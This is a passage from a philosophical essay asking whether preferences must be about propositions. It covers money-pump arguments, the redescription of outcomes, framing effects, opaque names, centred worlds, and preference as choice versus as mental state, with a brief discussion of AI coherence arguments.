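The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case a better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 outweighs the difference in title. As with the traveller's tickets, three trades bring her back to where she began. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 for C, $20 for B and $20 for A again, which leaves her $60 poorer.

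She could have avoided this if she had known what was coming. Suppose the dean tells her in advance that he will make exactly these three offers. She can then reason backwards. She would accept the last offer if she reached it, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $60 less. Refusing the second would leave her with C and $20 less, which she prefers. So she should accept the first offer and refuse the second. She then pays $20 for a contract that she prefers to the one she had. Gustafsson concludes that the pump is not very convincing if she doesn't know the offers in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

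He therefore relies on a version that he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the dean asks for money first. The dean explains all his offers at the outset:

1. She may pay $20 and keep A, which ends the matter.
2. If she refuses, she may exchange A for B at no charge, which also ends the matter.
3. If she refuses again, she may exchange A for C at no charge, or keep A.

At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers C to A. So the second offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer in effect a choice between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she will pay, even though she knows from the start that she could keep both A and the $20 by refusing every offer.

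This version also avoids a common objection to backward reasoning, that it often requires an agent to trust her own rationality even after she has made an irrational choice. Here each choice that the reasoning recommends would end the dealings, so she does not need that much trust. Gustafsson extends the pump until it costs her over $1,000,000, provided that her preferences remain cyclic when all the options improve by the same small amount. He doesn't think the size of the loss matters, as long as she pays something for what she could have kept for free.

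Gustafsson uses two principles to argue from the loss that the candidate's preferences are irrational. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The second is that if a set of preferences would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He thinks a person cannot be rational merely by luck, so a candidate with cyclic preferences is irrational even if she never meets a dean who would exploit them.

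According to Gustafsson, agents ultimately rank final outcomes and gambles on them. A final outcome is "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about". On this definition, the candidate ranks ways for things to turn out, including her title, her salary, the money in her purse and anything else that matters to her, rather than three sheets of paper or three jobs. Since a description of the world is true or false, this comes close to requiring propositions. But the definition is part of how Gustafsson states the theory, and whether the trades need it is a separate question.

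### What each step takes for granted

Sven Ove Hansson, who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences, distinguishes preferences among mutually exclusive alternatives, of which a person can have at most one, from preferences among compatible alternatives. The candidate's preferences among the three posts are of the first kind, because she can hold only one. Ann's preference for apples over pears is of the second kind, because she could have both. If someone offers her an apple for her pear, the terms of the deal make her compare having the apple without the pear with having the pear without the apple. This comparison can differ from the one behind her original preference. For example, someone who likes bread better than butter may gladly give up her second loaf for some butter.

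The strongest reason to think the money pump involves propositions is its use of the word "without". An apple has no negation and does not exclude a pear, but Ann's having only the apple excludes her having only the pear, and each of these can be true or false. A trading argument about fruit is therefore also an argument about states of possession, whether or not Ann thinks of it that way.

A trade must also take the agent from one alternative to the other. Someone can change jobs by signing a contract, but nobody can sell a woman who grew up in the mountains a childhood by the sea. Gustafsson calls an agent's preferences practical if, for each pair of alternatives she compares, she could possibly face a choice between them, however unlikely that choice is. He still has to defend the possibility of trades in one case from population ethics. Many people prefer A, a large population with very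 good lives, to B, a larger one in which every life is barely worth living. They prefer B to C, which consists of A and a great many extra people whose lives are slightly worse than those in B. And they prefer C to A, since C merely adds lives worth living.

These preferences are cyclic, but it is not obvious that anyone could trade on them. Suppose a person could have come into existence only through the exact causal history that produced her. Then no single series of offers could include the same extra people at every stage the pump requires. Gustafsson rejects this view of personal origins. He compares it to the view that a person could die only in the way she will in fact die, which he finds implausible. He may be right, but his argument against these preferences then depends on a claim about what makes someone the person she is.

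The candidate must also care about the $20. Gustafsson says that someone who does not prefer having more money can freely lose it without being irrational. The exploiter can take something else instead, such as her time, but she must value it. The loss must also be small enough for her to accept. Gustafsson holds that if a rational agent prefers one thing to another, she also prefers some slightly worse version of it to the other. Otherwise she could escape every pump by preferring never to pay. For someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as the smallest coins, Gustafsson replaces the small loss with a small chance of a loss.

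A money pump assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. A man who pays to exchange tea for wine in the evening, and wine for tea the next morning, ends up with tea again and less money, but he has been consistent about what he wants at each time of day. Hansson and others have objected that an agent who sees what is happening may revise her preferences. Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid the loss, the argument has succeeded. This is a good reply if she does give those up, but one commenter on Thornley's essay observed that she might instead keep the cycle and stop minding the payments. The pump shows that she cannot keep all her preferences and avoid the loss, but we need a further reason to say which ones she should give up.

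Last, she must foresee the offers and her own responses to them, because otherwise her loss may show only that she was ignorant. Gustafsson adds that only the options still open to her should affect her choice, not those she has already turned down. Thornley doubts that advanced artificial agents would choose this way. This doubt matters mainly for pumps that exploit gaps in preference.

### Admiring a painting and owning one

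Clara admires Vermeer more than Frans Hals, Hals more than Goya, and Goya more than Vermeer. This is because she thinks Vermeer paints light better than Hals, Hals handles a brush better than Goya, and Goya understands suffering better than Vermeer. She owns a small Goya. A dealer who has heard about her tastes offers her a Hals for the Goya and $1,000. The dealer plans to offer her a Vermeer for the Hals and another $1,000, and then the Goya for the Vermeer and another $1,000.

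Whether the dealer makes money depends on what Clara wants to own. If she is content with the picture she has, she refuses his first offer and loses nothing. If she wants the picture that would fetch the most at auction, and thinks that is the Vermeer, followed by the Hals, she accepts the first two offers and refuses the third. She has then spent $2,000 and owns the picture she most wanted. The dealer's plan works only if, for any two of the pictures, she would pay more than $1,000 to swap the one by the painter she admires less for the other. In that case she spends $3,000 and gets her Goya back. She then has cyclic preferences about owning pictures as well as cyclic admiration for painters, and she loses money because of her preferences about owning.

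Clara's admiration for painters may affect what she does without having any stable connection to what she would pay. It could show in what she says about them, or in whom she tries to imitate when she paints. To pump her for money in a museum, a guard would have to rely on a further preference about which paintings she looks at. Suppose he charges her a dollar each time she moves to another room. If she always wants to look at the painter she admires more, and will pay a dollar to do so, he can lead her in a circle and collect three dollars. But she might admire Goya above Vermeer and still find him too grim for a holiday.

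Gustafsson's principle about possible situations does not show that Clara's cyclic admiration is irrational. Someone who admires the painters as she does could also have cyclic preferences about owning their pictures, and so be open to exploitation. But the principle rules out only preferences that force a person into the loss, and Clara can keep her admiration and refuse to trade. Cyclic admiration may still be mistaken, because "more admirable than" may be like "taller than", which cannot hold in a circle. If so, Clara has misjudged the painters, and she would be making the same mistake even if there were no dealers.

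Money pumps therefore work only against attitudes that affect what someone would trade. This is easy to overlook with fruit because people usually want to eat what they like. Suppose that Ann likes apples more than pears, pears more than plums, and plums more than apples. A greengrocer can exploit her only if she would also give up a fruit she likes less, plus a little money, for one she likes more. If she is allergic to all three, she won't make those trades, so he can't exploit her.

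### Who describes the exchange

Clara's case does not show that someone who can lose money in this way must have a proposition in mind. A child with a vanilla ice cream and three coins might trade the vanilla and a coin for a strawberry ice cream, then the strawberry and a coin for a chocolate one, then the chocolate and her last coin for a vanilla one. She may think only of the flavour in front of her at each trade, but she still ends up with a vanilla ice cream and no coins.

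An onlooker can describe each exchange in propositional terms. Before the first trade, it is true that the child has vanilla and three coins, and afterwards it is true that she has strawberry and two. The two states exclude each other, and the trade takes her from one to the other, as the argument requires. But the child need not share the onlooker's description. Thoma (2024) allows for such a difference in *Reply to Hausman*. She contends that the best explanations of what people do will often involve mental states with coarser objects than the preferences that decision theorists ascribe to them. For example, their objects may be particular aspects of a bundle of goods rather than the whole bundle. Such states may also be partial evaluations, that is, evaluations of a thing in only one respect. The child's delight in strawberry could be such a state.

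When the dean asks for money first, the pump requires more of the candidate, because she must work out what she would do at offers she has not yet reached. This takes beliefs, such as the belief that she would accept contract C if she refused twice, and the content of such a belief is a proposition. But this requirement applies to how she foresees the trades, not to her preferences. She could combine these beliefs with a preference between the posts themselves, just as a person can plan a route to the sea because she likes the sea.

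An onlooker cannot use a coherence argument to predict what an agent will do next without first settling what the agent's preferences are about. In the comments on Thornley's essay, one critic argued that decision theory concerns only external behaviour, so all that matters is whether an agent's actions fit some utility function. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that pays to go round the same three flavours of ice cream. If its preferences are about flavours, it is wasting money, and a capable agent would change its behaviour. If they are about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants and so have no reason to change.

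A theorist who could choose any description of the outcomes could therefore make any agent count as coherent, or make a coherent agent count as incoherent. Gustafsson's definition of a final outcome prevents this by tying the description to what the agent cares about, although it leaves open how finely to divide outcomes. What the child cares about is a fact about her, and there can be evidence for it even if she has never thought that anything is the case. For example, if she cries when she ends up with vanilla again and no coins, she probably did not want to have each flavour in turn.

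## When two descriptions name the same outcome

Suppose all preferences are about propositions. Ann's preference for apples over pears might then be about the proposition that she eats an apple, that she eats one today, or that she eats one today after turning down a pear. These propositions are different sets of possible worlds, and whether Ann satisfies the axioms can depend on which one a theorist uses to describe her preference.

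### Maurice's holiday

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome gave the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering because he does not want to look like a coward. His preferences seem to form a cycle, like those of the candidate with the three contracts.

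Maurice can reply that he has four outcomes in mind and not three. As Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains, staying at home when the alternative was Rome is one outcome for him, and staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering is another, since only the second looks cowardly. From best to worst, his ranking is then:

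1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

This ranking is transitive. Amartya Sen redescribed the outcomes in the same way for a polite guest whose host offers her two pieces of fruit and will eat the one she leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but she takes the small apple over the big one to avoid seeming greedy. If the outcomes include how polite she has been, her preferences don't form a cycle either.

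Both replies are reasonable, but anyone can make them. Suppose somebody chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A for no reason. If the description of each option includes the alternative, then "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different outcomes. The three choices now involve six outcomes, and no outcome occurs in more than one choice, so the choices cannot violate transitivity. A utility function that gives 1 to the three outcomes she chose and 0 to the three she refused fits her behaviour. Broome asked, "Where will it all end?" If a theorist may always divide outcomes in this way, transitivity cannot rule out any pattern of choice.

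Transitivity does still restrict comparisons that nobody could act on. Maurice's four outcomes make six pairs, and he could face a choice between the members of only three of them. Nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down mountaineering, for example. In Gustafsson's terms his preference between those two is not practical, so a money pump cannot reach it. (Savage's constant acts raised a similar difficulty.)

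Broome proposed two rules to stop the division. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets theorists divide outcomes as they like but requires indifference between any two whose differences do not justify a preference. Suppose that looking like a coward does not justify a preference. The first rule then merges Maurice's two ways of staying at home, and his cycle returns. The second lets them remain separate but requires him to be indifferent between them, which he cannot be while he ranks Rome and mountaineering between them. If looking like a coward does justify a preference, he satisfies both rules and keeps his transitive ranking.

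To apply either rule, one must already know which preferences are reasonable. Broome made this point against followers of David Hume. Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. A moderate Humean holds that any preference can be rational if it is consistent with the agent's other preferences. Broome argued that she must reject both rules, since each condemns particular preferences, and that without them she has to allow every pattern of choice. There is also a risk of circularity. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports his complaint that we cannot use Broome's rule to assess people's preferences unless we already have a complete theory of which preferences are rational.

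Some philosophers have looked for a rule that depends on what Maurice cares about instead of what he ought to care about. James Dreier would ask him whether he prefers mountaineering because of how it compares with staying at home in particular. If Maurice had not noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or had noticed and did not care, he would be irrational. If he does care, he should also prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering, although he can only imagine acting on that preference.

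Mamou objects that reasonable people can fail this last test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but because of how home relates to Rome. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because she would be homesick in Italy if she knew she could have stayed at home. She may well prefer skiing to staying at home whatever else was on offer, so she fails Dreier's test, yet her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. Dreier could test all such imaginary comparisons, but Mamou finds it implausible that people must settle them before they choose. He concludes that decision theory assumes a choice's description captures everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory must determine when it does.

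Philip Pettit thought that such a theory would have to be about properties. If John wants to go to the cinema tonight but going would disappoint his mother, then in Pettit's view these two properties of the evening move him, rather than the evening as a whole. We could then count outcomes as different for John when they differ in a property he cares about. This seems right as an account of what the theorist should write down, and it would let Maurice keep his four outcomes. But it doesn't help against someone who claims to care about every difference.

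The problem of explaining away cyclic preferences by redescribing the outcomes is worse if preferences are about propositions than if they are about things. If Ann ranks the fruits themselves, an apple is the same option whatever she turned down to get it, so redescription can't remove a cycle in her ranking. But a proposition about her eating an apple can always be made more specific, for example by adding what she turned down, so the theorist needs a reason to stop at a particular level of detail.

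### Utilities over whole histories

In debates about artificial intelligence, critics of coherence arguments have divided outcomes as finely as possible. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah supposes that we know an agent's entire policy, meaning which action it would take after every possible history of the universe. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximizes U.

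The construction works for any behaviour at all. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function of this kind, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Nobody can exploit them, and it is unclear what exploiting them would mean, because they do not seem to want anything. Shah concludes that one cannot infer that a system pursues goals just because it can be modelled as maximizing expected utility. He points out that his example does not involve chance. If each action leads to a known result, the axioms about lotteries impose no constraints, and only transitivity remains.

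In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo asks what outcomes would have to be for observed behaviour to count as incoherent. He considers an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, which Ngo calls world-trajectories, the agent may prefer histories in which it travels in a circle. If outcomes are world-states, snapshots of the universe at one moment, the agent has paid $150 to get back to where it started, although it could have stayed there.

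World-states therefore make the axioms informative, but Ngo thinks they also exclude reasonable preferences. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. There may be no world-state that shows whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers could be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because it is a little older and remembers the trip. We ignore such differences because they do not matter to us, but no coherence theorem prevents an agent from caring about them a great deal. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the general argument.

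Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that these arguments were not meant to cover twitching robots. In Grace's summary, the lesson is that whatever you care about, you do best to assign it consistent values and maximize the expected sum. This presupposes that you care about something, and we can't tell whether you are getting it by constructing a utility function from your behaviour afterwards.

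Another reply shows that the axioms regain their content when the outcomes are restricted. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a setting where only the final state has value and every action has a known result. Suppose a machine can end up at A or B. From one starting point it goes to A when it could have reached B, and from another it goes to B when it could have reached A. Its policy is optimal only if A and B are equally valuable, in which case every policy is optimal. The theorem generalizes this example. A policy reveals inconsistent preferences exactly when no values could make it optimal except those that are the same for every final state.

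Whether an actual system cares only about final states is a separate question. People often train AI systems by rewarding results, which tends to weed out systems that waste resources going in circles. That may be a good reason to expect such systems to care about results, but it comes from how people build them. Shah argued only that the axioms give no such reason.

### One plan, two descriptions

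If propositions are sets of worlds, two descriptions that are true in the same worlds express the same proposition, which also limits how finely anyone can divide outcomes. The agent must then rank the two descriptions alike, but people often don't.

In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined that a disease threatened 600 lives and chose between two plans. Some descriptions counted the people who would be saved:

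- A1: 200 people are saved.
- A2: All 600 are saved with probability 1/3, and nobody is saved with probability 2/3.

Others counted the people who would die:

- B1: 400 people die.
- B2: Nobody dies with probability 1/3, and all 600 die with probability 2/3.

With 600 people at risk, A1 and B1 describe the same plan, and so do A2 and B2. But people tend to prefer A1 to A2 and B2 to B1. If someone has both preferences, and those preferences are between sets of worlds, then she strictly prefers one proposition to another and also the second to the first, which is impossible by the definition of strict preference.

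One could object that "200 people are saved" might mean that at least 200 are. This escape is harder to find in an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, which Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, describe. The participants chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, given these figures for 100 patients:

| | Alive after treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
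|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Only 18 per cent preferred radiation when the figures counted survivors, as here, but 44 per cent did when they counted deaths (10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation). Different people saw the two versions, so the experiment does not show how any one person would respond to both. But if the groups were alike, at least a quarter of people would choose differently depending on the description.

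A dishonest adviser could exploit people whose preferences depend on how the plans are described. Suppose an official will pay a little to replace the risky plan with the sure one when a leaflet gives the number of lives saved, and a little to switch back when it gives the number of deaths. By alternating the leaflets, the adviser could charge her repeatedly. Gustafsson's principle rules out paying for what one *knows* one could have kept for free, so it applies to her only if she sees that the leaflets describe the same two plans. Most people who discovered this would probably be embarrassed and change one of their preferences.

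Frederic Schick's example is different, because his agent knows all the relevant facts. A doctor operating on a heinous murderer assigns one utility to "the patient lives" and another to "the murderer lives". Schick held that to explain such a person we need his "understandings" as well as his beliefs and desires. These are the ways he sees an outcome, and they give it its power to motivate him. The doctor may work hard to save the man if he sees him as his patient, but may hesitate if he sees him as a murderer. Someone who knew only which worlds the doctor preferred could not predict which he would do.

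According to Buchak, Bermúdez accepts part of this defence. He distinguishes between using decision theory to guide an agent's choices, to assess them, and to explain or predict them. He agrees that a theory that ignored descriptions could not fully explain or predict what people do in the disease case or the doctor's. But he thinks Schick's proposal fails as a standard for assessing choices, because it offers no way to criticize how somebody understands an outcome and it abandons the principle that equivalent options must count as the same. He takes that principle to follow from expected utility theory itself. Buchak suggests that setting up a decision problem badly may be a fault other than irrationality in the decision theorist's sense.

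It is also unclear whether the doctor's preferences are inconsistent. He can recognize both that saving a patient is good in one respect and that letting a murderer live is bad in another. These look like what Thoma calls partial evaluations. To decide whether to go on operating, he has to weigh the two, and it would be hard to defend an overall preference that still changed with how he described the man.

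### One person, two names

People can also treat equivalent descriptions differently because they do not know that the descriptions are equivalent. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, imagines Tom, who is confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubts that Eric Blair is. Both names refer to the same man, so on the usual view of names Tom has two different degrees of belief in the same set of worlds. Mahtani concludes that degrees of belief are opaque, meaning that they depend on how the person they concern is named or described. In LSE's *Names that contain multitudes*, she compares this to an object that casts two shadows, where a degree of belief that seems to be about the object is really about one of the shadows.

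Preferences can also depend on how an outcome is described. In *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1* (2017), Mahtani argues that a rational person can rank two claims differently even though they are true in the same worlds. Bovens, in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024), attributes the same view of preference to Mahtani's book. Suppose that Tom has a voucher for any book by Eric Blair and pays a bookseller £5 to exchange it for a voucher for any book by George Orwell. Blair and Orwell are the same person, so Tom has paid for what he already had. But he didn't know that, so his loss shows that he lacked information, not that his preferences were irrational.

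The same opacity affects judgements about what is good for other people. A common principle in welfare economics recommends one policy over another if it gives everyone prospects that are at least as good and gives someone better prospects. Suppose a grant of £100 will go to the elder of two sisters, Amy and Beth, and an official does not know which sister is elder. Described by name, each sister has an even chance of £100, worth £50 on average, so both have better prospects than under a rival scheme that pays each £40. Described as "the elder sister" and "the younger sister", one gets £100 and the other gets nothing, so the younger would do better under the rival scheme. Mahtani argues that the principle is incoherent as it stands, because a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to her.

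She considers two kinds of solution for the theory of belief. One keeps possible worlds but reinterprets what Tom believes, for example by treating "George Orwell" as short for a description that Blair might not have satisfied. The other adds impossible worlds, such as one in which Orwell and Blair are different men. All the versions she examines have difficulties. Adding impossible worlds is less of a problem for a representation theorem than it sounds, because Savage's proof needs a set of mutually exclusive states, whether or not those states are really possible. This solution makes Tom coherent by giving him a state he has not ruled out, but it would not help Schick's doctor, who has already ruled out any state in which his patient is not the murderer.

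### Ranking programs

Most decision theories start with a set of states and a set of outcomes, but real choices come with neither. Someone deciding whether to buy shares starts with options such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and only then considers what might make one option turn out better than another. Blume and colleagues therefore start with the agent's ranking of programs, which are strings of symbols in a simple programming language, and derive the states and outcomes from that ranking.

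The language contains basic choices, such as buying the shares, and basic tests, such as whether the economy will be strong next year. One can combine tests with "and" and "not", and build longer programs with "if … then … else". If the agent's ranking of programs satisfies certain axioms, there exist a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability function, a utility function, and a way of reading each program as a function from states to outcomes, such that she prefers one program to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. In each state, "if t then a else b" yields what a yields there if t is true, and what b yields there otherwise. The ranking may also have gaps, in which case a set of probability or utility functions replaces the single one.

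This theory allows the preferences of the patients in McNeil's experiment. Suppose one test is that 34 of 100 surgery patients are alive after five years, and another is that 66 of them are dead. The language doesn't connect these tests, so the states derived from a patient's ranking may include one in which the first is true and the second is false. She can then rank surgery differently under the two descriptions without violating any axiom. A more sophisticated patient accepts, as part of her theory of the world, that each test is true exactly when the other is. For her, programs that differ only in which of these tests they use yield the same outcome in every state, so she must be indifferent between them.

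The derived outcomes are therefore as fine-grained as the agent's own understanding, which makes the theory a better description of people than one that starts with possible worlds. But the axioms alone give no grounds for criticizing a patient who has failed to see that 34 alive out of 100 means 66 dead, so criticizing her also requires an appeal to arithmetic.

The theorem also bears on what preferences must be about. The agent ranks programs, which are instructions and, like apples, are neither true nor false. Propositions enter through the tests in those programs, much as they entered through the conditions of Ramsey's bets. The agent needs sentences to specify when she would do one thing and when another.

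### Preferences about oneself

Sets of possible worlds can also be too coarse for an agent who knows all the relevant facts and confuses no names. In David Lewis's 1979 example, two gods live in the same world. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every proposition true of their world, so he knows which world it is, but neither knows which of the two gods he is.

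Their world contains both gods either way, so if one of them hopes that he is the one who throws manna, he isn't hoping for one world rather than another. Lewis concluded that the objects of such attitudes are properties. To believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and to want something is to want to have a property. Ordinary propositions are a special case, because wanting it to rain can be wanting to live in a world where it rains. A property, on this view, is a set of possible individuals. Many philosophers speak instead of centred worlds, which are worlds with a particular person and time marked.

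Decision theory can adopt this proposal almost unchanged because properties combine as propositions do. The property of throwing manna or thunderbolts is the union of two sets, and the property of not throwing manna is the complement of one of them. We can therefore assign probabilities to properties and use Jeffrey's formula as before. Adam Elga has argued that someone should give equal probability to two positions in the same world if his experience would be indistinguishable in them. If the gods' experiences are indistinguishable, each should give a probability of 1/2 to being the manna god. If being the manna god has desirability 10 and being the other god has desirability 0, then being one or the other has desirability 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5. Savage's theorem also needs no change, since its states can be centred worlds.

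If propositions are sets of worlds, Lewis's example of the gods shows that not all preferences are about propositions. But it gives little support to the view that Ann simply likes apples. Lewis meant properties that Ann would ascribe to herself, such as being about to eat an apple, whereas sweetness and crispness are properties of the fruit. His proposal expands what a that-clause can express but still requires something like a that-clause.

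### Refining what one wants

An agent may also find that her own descriptions have been too coarse. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), an arborist and a baker find a rare wild orange, and both claim it. At first each sees only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over the whole of it and risking getting nothing, so any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. Then they think about what they want. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind, to flavour pastries. If the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, both do better than they expected to by dividing the orange.

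London and Mohseni model this in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, where one can always split a proposition into more specific ones. Refining an act A, such as dividing the orange, means replacing it with "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where B₁ and B₂ are the two ways of carrying it out. The agent does not know in advance what these will turn out to be worth, but her present valuation must equal the value she expects A to have after she has thought about it:

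U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂].

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two refined acts, q is the probability of the first given A, and E is the average over the results she thinks her reflection might have. Under this condition, she cannot expect reflection to make A look better or worse overall.

She can nevertheless expect to gain from reflection. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5, and reflection will show that one way of dividing it is worth 8 and the other 2, with q = 1/2. The average is still 5, but if she can choose how to divide the orange, she will choose the way worth 8. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility, provided one thinks the refined acts might differ in value. They extend the result to conflicts where one party's gain is the other's loss. If both refine their values,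 this can be expected to create gains for both, and in a standard model of bargaining it leaves both better off in expectation. They advise refining one's values before maximizing expected utility.

A money pump would not have led the arborist and the baker to this advice, because each could have had complete and transitive preferences between dividing the orange and fighting over it, and no series of trades would have exposed a mistake. They lacked a distinction that mattered to them. Unlike a distinction drawn only to excuse a cycle, their new one changes what they do. It also happens to match a physical division in the fruit, so they could have reached the same bargain by thinking about seeds and rind, without thinking about propositions. But if they had disagreed about whether to pick the orange now or let it ripen, dividing the fruit into parts would not have helped.

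## Preference as choice and preference as attitude

Someone who saw only the bargain between the arborist and the baker could not tell whether they were thinking about seeds and rind or about propositions. Whether this matters depends on what a preference is. How a person thinks about her options is not part of her preference if preferring is just choosing, but it may be if a preference is a state of mind that leads her to choose.

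In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood finds two main senses of "prefer" in dictionaries: liking one thing more than another, and choosing one thing over another. Some decision theorists use the word in a third sense, to mean judging one option better than another. Wedgwood distinguishes all three from a looser use. When people say that Ann prefers apples to pears, they usually mean that, over many occasions, she tends to like or choose apples. Decision theory ranks particular prospects, such as her eating the apple now on the table, which can happen only once. So the everyday remark may mention kinds of fruit because it sums up many preferences, each of which could still be about propositions.

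### Choosing

Economists commonly hold that Ann prefers an apple to a pear if she chooses the apple, or would choose it, when she can have either. Modern defenders of the view can accept that people have minds. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this reading by arguing that people choose in many ways, such as from habit, on impulse or after long thought, and that a theory of consistent choice can cover all of these without modelling any of them.

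Her main example is her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both drinks are available on both days. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for a meeting on the second day. If he describes the outcomes as "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", her choices seem to show that she is indifferent between them. But she would have made the same choices even if he had mislaid the drink she wanted and she had needed to look for it. That suggests she strictly prefers coffee on the first day and tea on the second, which no consistent ranking of the two outcomes allows. He therefore has to add the caffeine and the meeting to his descriptions. To cover other mornings, he must also add whether she is late and whether they are running out of milk.

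On this reading, the axioms constrain an agent's choices and do not require her to want anything to be the case. The theorist supplies the long descriptions. Thoma concedes that these must fit what the agent believes or perceives. If the flatmate has filled the coffee jar with tea leaves, he can't count Johanna's reaching for the jar as a choice of tea. So he needs to know something about how her options appear to her, but this could be what she perceives, and it need not include most of the details in his model.

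Savage noticed that choice is not always a reliable test of preference, because someone who is indifferent between two options may still have to take one. Wedgwood suggests dividing a choice into two steps. The agent first decides which options are eligible, then picks one arbitrarily if there are several. Preferring one option to another would then mean counting the first as eligible and ruling out the second.

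He thinks even this version fails. Suppose a woman can have a career in the army or a career in the church, and neither seems better to her, so she counts both as eligible. Then somebody offers her the same army career with $500 more pay as a third option. She rules out the worse-paid army career, but the better-paid one and the church remain eligible. By the definition, she now prefers the church to the worse-paid army career, although she did not when those were her only options. No utility function can fit both facts, because the utility of a prospect must not depend on what else is on offer.

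An economist could avoid this result by defining preference in terms of choices between two options. Offered two careers at a time, the woman prefers the better-paid army career to the worse-paid one and has no preference between the church and either of them. These preferences are incomplete, but they also explain her choice among all three, provided she rules out an option only when she prefers another available one. So the example seems to be a problem for completeness more than for the view that preferences are choices.

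### Comparing in the mind

Many philosophers want decision theory to explain choices as well as record them. David Lewis described it as the core of our common-sense theory of persons, in which people act because of what they believe and desire. If Ann's preference for the apple is just her choice of it, her preference cannot explain her choice. Daniel Hausman therefore takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, a state of mind in which someone ranks one option above another in light of everything she thinks relevant.

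This reading makes it harder to do without propositions. The order axioms could apply to comparative attitudes towards two cups, but an evaluation of everything relevant has to reflect the meeting as well as the coffee. It is hard to see how Johanna could take the meeting into account without representing that there is one.

Thoma doubts that people usually have such states. Half asleep in the morning, she thinks of delicious coffee and makes some. She has never formed an attitude to drinking coffee on a day when she has no important meeting, is not late and has enough left for her flatmate. A meeting would have blocked the impulse and made her think again. She can therefore choose consistently without ranking the detailed outcomes, perhaps because she has learned which habits serve her well. In decision field theory, a model from psychology, a person's attention moves at random from one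 aspect of an option to another. The person adds up their reactions and chooses when the total reaches a threshold, so they may never have considered all the aspects together.

She also doesn't think that detailed preferences would explain much. Suppose a child swaps one picture card for another and, when an adult asks why, says, "Because I preferred it." The adult wanted to know whether the card was prettier, completed a set or gave some advantage in a game. Replacing "it" with a full description of the card and the situation would not help, because the adult still could not tell which features the child chose the card for and which the child merely put up with. A simpler attitude to one feature explains the swap, and an observer can infer that attitude from a pattern of choices.

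A defender of Hausman's reading could say that whatever makes Johanna stop and think before a meeting is a detailed preference, even if she is not conscious of it. Thoma answers that we lose nothing by supposing that her weighing leads to a choice with no further mental state in between. This is persuasive for choices about coffee, but less so for comparisons that nobody could act on, such as Maurice's ranking of two ways of staying at home. His weighing cannot lead to a choice, so either his ranking is a state of mind or he has no such preference. Thoma's argument also concerns how detailed the objects of attitudes are, not whether they are propositions. Her own example of a simple attitude, a desire "that I drink some coffee", has a proposition as its object.

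It is also unclear whether the basic states that move people to act are comparisons or desires for single things. Armin Schulz argues in *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015) that the structure of rational choice theory cannot settle the matter. After all, desires of different strengths would also yield a ranking. But he thinks some observed patterns in people's decisions are easier to explain if the basic states are comparative.

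Wedgwood thinks the axioms cannot be about preference if preference is simply liking. Someone may, without being irrational, like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. She can like an evening with him more than an evening alone in one way and less in another, so her likings do not give a single ranking of the two evenings. To rank them, she would have to reason about both considerations, and Wedgwood argues that the result would be closer to a choice or a judgement than to a liking.

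### Judging better

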